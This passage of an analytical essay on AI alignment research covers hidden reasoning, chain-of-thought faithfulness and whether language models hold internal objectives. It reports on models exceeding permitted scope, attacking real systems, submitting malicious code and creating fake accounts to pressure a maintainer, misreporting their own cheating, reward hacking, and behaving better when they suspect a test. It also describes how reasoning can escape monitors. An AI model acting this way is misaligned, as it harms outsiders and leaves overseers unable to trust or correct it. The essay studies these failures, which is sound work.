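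Anthropic concluded that filler helps Mythos Preview only to a limited extent, and that the computation it allows must be almost entirely parallel. If the model's written reasoning doesn't legibly discuss a topic, Anthropic expects the model to do no sophisticated sequential reasoning about it beyond what fits in one forward pass. That would rule out a long hidden search, but not a short or highly parallel one.

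### What the written steps leave out

Even if a model needs its written steps, they may leave out something that influenced its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model chooses B without the note and C with it, the note probably changed the answer, and researchers can check whether the note appears in the written steps.

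Brauer and colleagues summarize several such experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave plausible explanations that left out biases planted in the prompts' examples. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that in many settings, reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justified their answers after the fact when ordinary prompts, with no planted biases, asked them to compare things.

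A hint reveals the answer, so the model can use it without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that tasks requiring written reasoning are different. They found that models struggle to hide the relevant steps of that reasoning from a reader unless they get substantial help. This fits the limits on a single pass, because the intermediate results of a long calculation have to be stored somewhere.

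The text could in principle store those results in a private code. Anthropic tested this by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model's performance didn't suffer, so the useful information was in the text's ordinary meaning, not its exact wording.

But this reply covers only what the calculation needs. Suppose a hint leads a model to try one method first, and the model then writes out a long, correct solution with that method. Every step could be necessary and accurate even if the text never mentions the hint. Likewise, a written search is more likely to show the candidates and intermediate results than the reasons for trying one candidate before another.

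A model may also settle on an answer before it finishes writing. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who could decode a model's final answer from its activations long before a monitor reading the text could detect it. If the answer is already fixed, any alternatives the model discusses afterward do not help select it. As with the tic-tac-toe model that misdescribed the board, text that looks like a search is not enough to show that a search produced the answer.

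### Longer reasoning in activations

Developers can also change a model so that it reasons for longer without words. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's last activation vector goes straight back in as the next input, so the model doesn't have to choose a token after each reasoning step. A looped transformer, such as the one Geiping and colleagues studied in 2025, runs some of its layers repeatedly.

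Both designs can carry more information from one step to the next than text can. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most log₂(129,000), or about 17 bits. Each of its activation vectors contains about 7,000 numbers. Much of that capacity may be unusable, but a vector could plausibly represent several partial plans at once, while a token is only a single word or part of one.

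These designs would also remove one of the main obstacles to search inside a transformer, which is that it can't reuse a layer within a forward pass. A looped model that runs a block of 20 layers ten times gets 200 layers of sequential computation from one set of weights. It could learn a single way to extend or evaluate a plan and apply it on every loop, much as the Sokoban network does. Training would still have to find such a procedure, and it might find better heuristics instead.

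Other methods remove or replace the readable text without adding loops. Deng and colleagues (2024) gradually deleted written steps during fine-tuning, and their model solved over half of a set of grade-school math problems with no visible reasoning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens that have no meaning in human language. The model can still use these tokens to feed results back to its first layer, so the sequential limit on filler doesn't apply.

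The published examples are research systems, and it is unclear whether any widely used model works this way. Baherwani and colleagues expect frontier companies to move toward such models. Silent computation could make models cheaper to run, and competitors couldn't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the output. But silent computation may be hard to achieve with an ordinary transformer. When Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

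## Whether language models have an internal objective

The 2019 account involves both search and a mesa-objective, which is an objective the network acquires in training. In most of the cases so far, the goal came from the prompt instead: a vertex to reach, a sound to match, or the number 24. The exceptions are the path strengths of the Sokoban network and the squared error that the regression transformers reduce, and each applies to only one kind of problem. A language model handles thousands of kinds, so any mesa-objective it has should apply to many of them, whatever the user has asked for.

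### What would count as finding one

As the bottle cap illustrates, behavior alone can't reveal such an objective. For a language model, let π(a | s) be the probability that it chooses option a in situation s, and define

$$V(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If V scores each option by how likely the model is to choose it, the model's most likely choice always has the highest V, even if the model uses only heuristics. This V describes the model's behavior without explaining it. An objective explains the behavior only if the network computes it before choosing and uses the same one in many different tasks.

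Suppose a coding assistant sometimes rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. If this is because it has an objective, such as getting the best score from whoever checks its work, researchers should be able to find a quantity in its activations that is higher for options a checker would approve. Reversing that quantity should make the model avoid those options as skillfully as it used to seek them, in essays and data analysis as well as in code. If the reversal changes only what the model does with failing tests, the researchers have found a learned disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. If the model starts writing nonsense, the reversal has damaged it.

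Nobody has reported a result like this for the models that misbehaved most seriously in 2026. But investigators ran many experiments on those models, and the results narrow down what the misbehavior depended on.

### Four intrusions and what stopped them

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden text from a practice network. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human involvement, and when they could not finish the exercise as intended, they targeted real systems.

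Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favored continuing and for keeping going when their actions could do harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts by the models to conceal what they had done.

To see what the behavior depended on, the investigators restarted three of the models partway through their records, after editing what each model had read or written:

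| Model | How it described its target | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until late in the run | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
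| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

"Find the text by any means" is therefore a poor description of these models' behavioral objectives. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission. Mythos 5 gave up its original plan when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The internal model's target shut down partway through the exercise. When the investigators offered the model a way to end the task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns of the shutdown in every rerun.

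A better description is that the models try to finish the exercise unless something unmistakable rules it out. This description is a summary of the reruns, much like V above, and it fits more than one mechanism. A model might weigh success against harm and give harm too little weight, or it might have a strong habit of persisting that only certain kinds of text interrupt.

One result favors habit over an internal objective. The investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. A planner that treated the rule as a constraint should respect it equally in all three cases. But a planner that loses track of old instructions would show the same decline, so the result doesn't rule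 out an objective.

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, using the same kind of tool that had described Opus 4.6's planned rhymes in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool's description of its activations suggested that the surroundings were real. Some descriptions of its later answers mentioned building a justification for continuing. The investigators called this evidence weak because the tool can invent details and the model was writing a justification at the time. Even if the descriptions are accurate, they concern what the model represented about its situation and don't identify anything that scored its options.

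### An objective that training could not tell apart

Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent skillfully heads for red objects instead of doors, and the incidents can be read the same way. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on imitation websites and computers, where reckless actions harm no real people. In those tasks, a model that cares about not harming real people can behave exactly like one that doesn't.

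Anthropic found some support for this in its training records. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were in fact simulated, and the investigators suspect that such tasks bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But these excuses became less common during training, so training did not obviously reward them, and the investigation found no definite cause.

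Before release, Anthropic had removed a few training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting that a task was impossible. It later trained another version from the same halfway point with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median score was 2 for this version and 4 for the released one. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The experiment shows that training can change the behavior, but it doesn't show whether the training changed an objective or taught the model when to stop.

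### Condemning an attack and continuing it

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

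The institute then replayed the incident in simulation. When a task involves more text than a model can read at once, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

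After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would do harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not, possibly because it was more likely to suspect that its conduct was being tested.

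The edits changed the model's stated judgment of harm without changing what it did, so whatever produces that judgment has little control over the action. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it had actually computed the sum another way. A researcher looking for a model's objective who found a representation of harm by asking the model questions might have found the part that answers questions rather than the part that chooses actions.

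Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, such as inferring from a file of instructions for AI assistants that the maintainer must be an AI. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyze.

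A less purposeful explanation may be that once a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, it stays consistent with its own text. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from Anthropic's incident alone, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of it that way. The preceding text therefore strongly affected how the model read the evidence, but either a wish to continue or a tendency to be consistent would produce this gap.

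The team also built 100 new simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They classified the main reason the models gave when they held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
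| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models behaved identically on this measure, but their stated reasons suggest that they would behave differently if the attack were easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

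Models also commonly break rules in less dramatic ways. In its tests of cyber abilities, UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. UK AISI never prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated at least sometimes. When asked about it afterwards, they said they had done something wrong less than half the time.

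### Reward as the goal

One explanation is that models have learned to pursue high scores. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model representing a grader and acting on what it believes that grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, a test, or a system monitoring the deployed model. Partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, without special prompting. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Seeking approval to protect another objective would be what the 2019 paper called deceptive alignment.

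Reward-seeking is the account closest to a mesa-objective, because a single criterion would guide the model's choices in every graded task. The best experimental support comes from a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simulated exercise with no honest solution, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Learning to cheat on ordinary tasks had led to much more serious misconduct.

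However, it could have spread as a disposition. A model that has learned to get around whatever blocks its task would also attack the company, even if it had no internal representation of a grader. In the real incidents, the investigators described models set on completing an exercise. That is a different goal from scoring well, but the two are hard to separate because training usually rewards completed tasks. Defenders of the reward-seeking account can reply that if success and reward nearly always coincide in training, a reward-seeker will look like a model that is trying hard to do its task but has poor judgment.

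The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises, but Järviniemi and colleagues also found that these models suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave well only when they think they are being graded. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing only what a model represents about its grader, for instance by steering, and checking whether its choices in unrelated tasks change as a result.

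### Drives and characters

A model might instead have several drives that the context switches on and off. Persistence could dominate in a long technical task, deference just after an instruction, and concern for others when somebody asks a moral question. The model would then not rank its options by any single quantity. This account fits the fading reminders and the models that condemn an attack they go on to carry out. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models that assisted fraud in one scenario and coached whistleblowers in another, which would be hard to explain with one simple goal. The evidence would be stronger if a single model did both.

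This account resembles the picture of arithmetic as many overlapping rules. Like other flexible theories, it has the weakness that one can add a drive to explain every new observation. It becomes testable if researchers can locate a drive in the model. Suppressing a drive for persistence, for example, should change how the model behaves on long technical tasks but not how it answers short moral questions, whereas changing a true mesa-objective should affect both. A critic could also reply that a single objective looks like several drives whenever the model's picture of its situation changes with the context. Someone who wants only to keep a job may likewise be bold in one meeting and cautious in the next because they see the two situations differently.

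Another possibility is that the model plays a character. It learns from human text to continue the words of many kinds of people, and later training makes it speak as one of them, a helpful assistant. Its behavior would then depend on the character it has learned to associate with the assistant. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward but contained no examples of it. The models later exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. This training never rewarded an exploit, so the effect must have come from what the documents conveyed about Claude. The team presented the work as preliminary.

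*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes a second experiment, in which Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on such tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals and to sabotage research, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not pick up the other behaviors.

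Reward alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because the cheating earned reward in both versions. The difference makes sense if the model is learning about a character, because someone who cheats against the rules is probably untrustworthy in other ways, which doesn't follow if the cheating was allowed. But the permission might have worked more simply, by tying the cheating to one kind of prompt so that it did not spread to others.

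A model that plays a character may also have an internal objective. To write convincingly as someone who wants something, the model may have to represent what that person wants and work out how to get it. The objective would then belong to the character and could disappear when the model adopts a different character. Intervening on the objective should therefore work across many tasks, but only while the character stays the same.

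### Failures without a goal

The last explanation is that many failures serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested it by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. Both models have a mean squared error of 16, but only the first looks as if it were aiming at a different answer. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the measure that compares probabilities.

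Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also divided each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance accounted for a clearly larger share of the errors in the longer half, though the two halves were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

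With the 2019 hypothesis in mind, they also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a hand-written optimizer as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment measured the steps the networks wrote out, so it doesn't establish that they optimized anything internally.

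These results count against the expectation that more capable models automatically pursue a goal more coherently. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important limit: their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, well-chosen training objectives. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. If a model's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 12, its incoherence is 75%. Averaging 12 independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 20% but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging is rarely possible for actions that can't be undone, though other kinds of error correction might help.

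Incoherence in this sense describes Mythos 5 poorly. It attacked in every replay with 16 edits, and its invalid arguments all favored the same conclusion. The internal research model was less consistent. When Anthropic replayed its deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The measure also compares only repeated attempts at the same task. A model that always attacks when working and always condemns the attack when questioned would count as perfectly consistent in each setting, and the measure would not detect the conflict between its actions and its answers.
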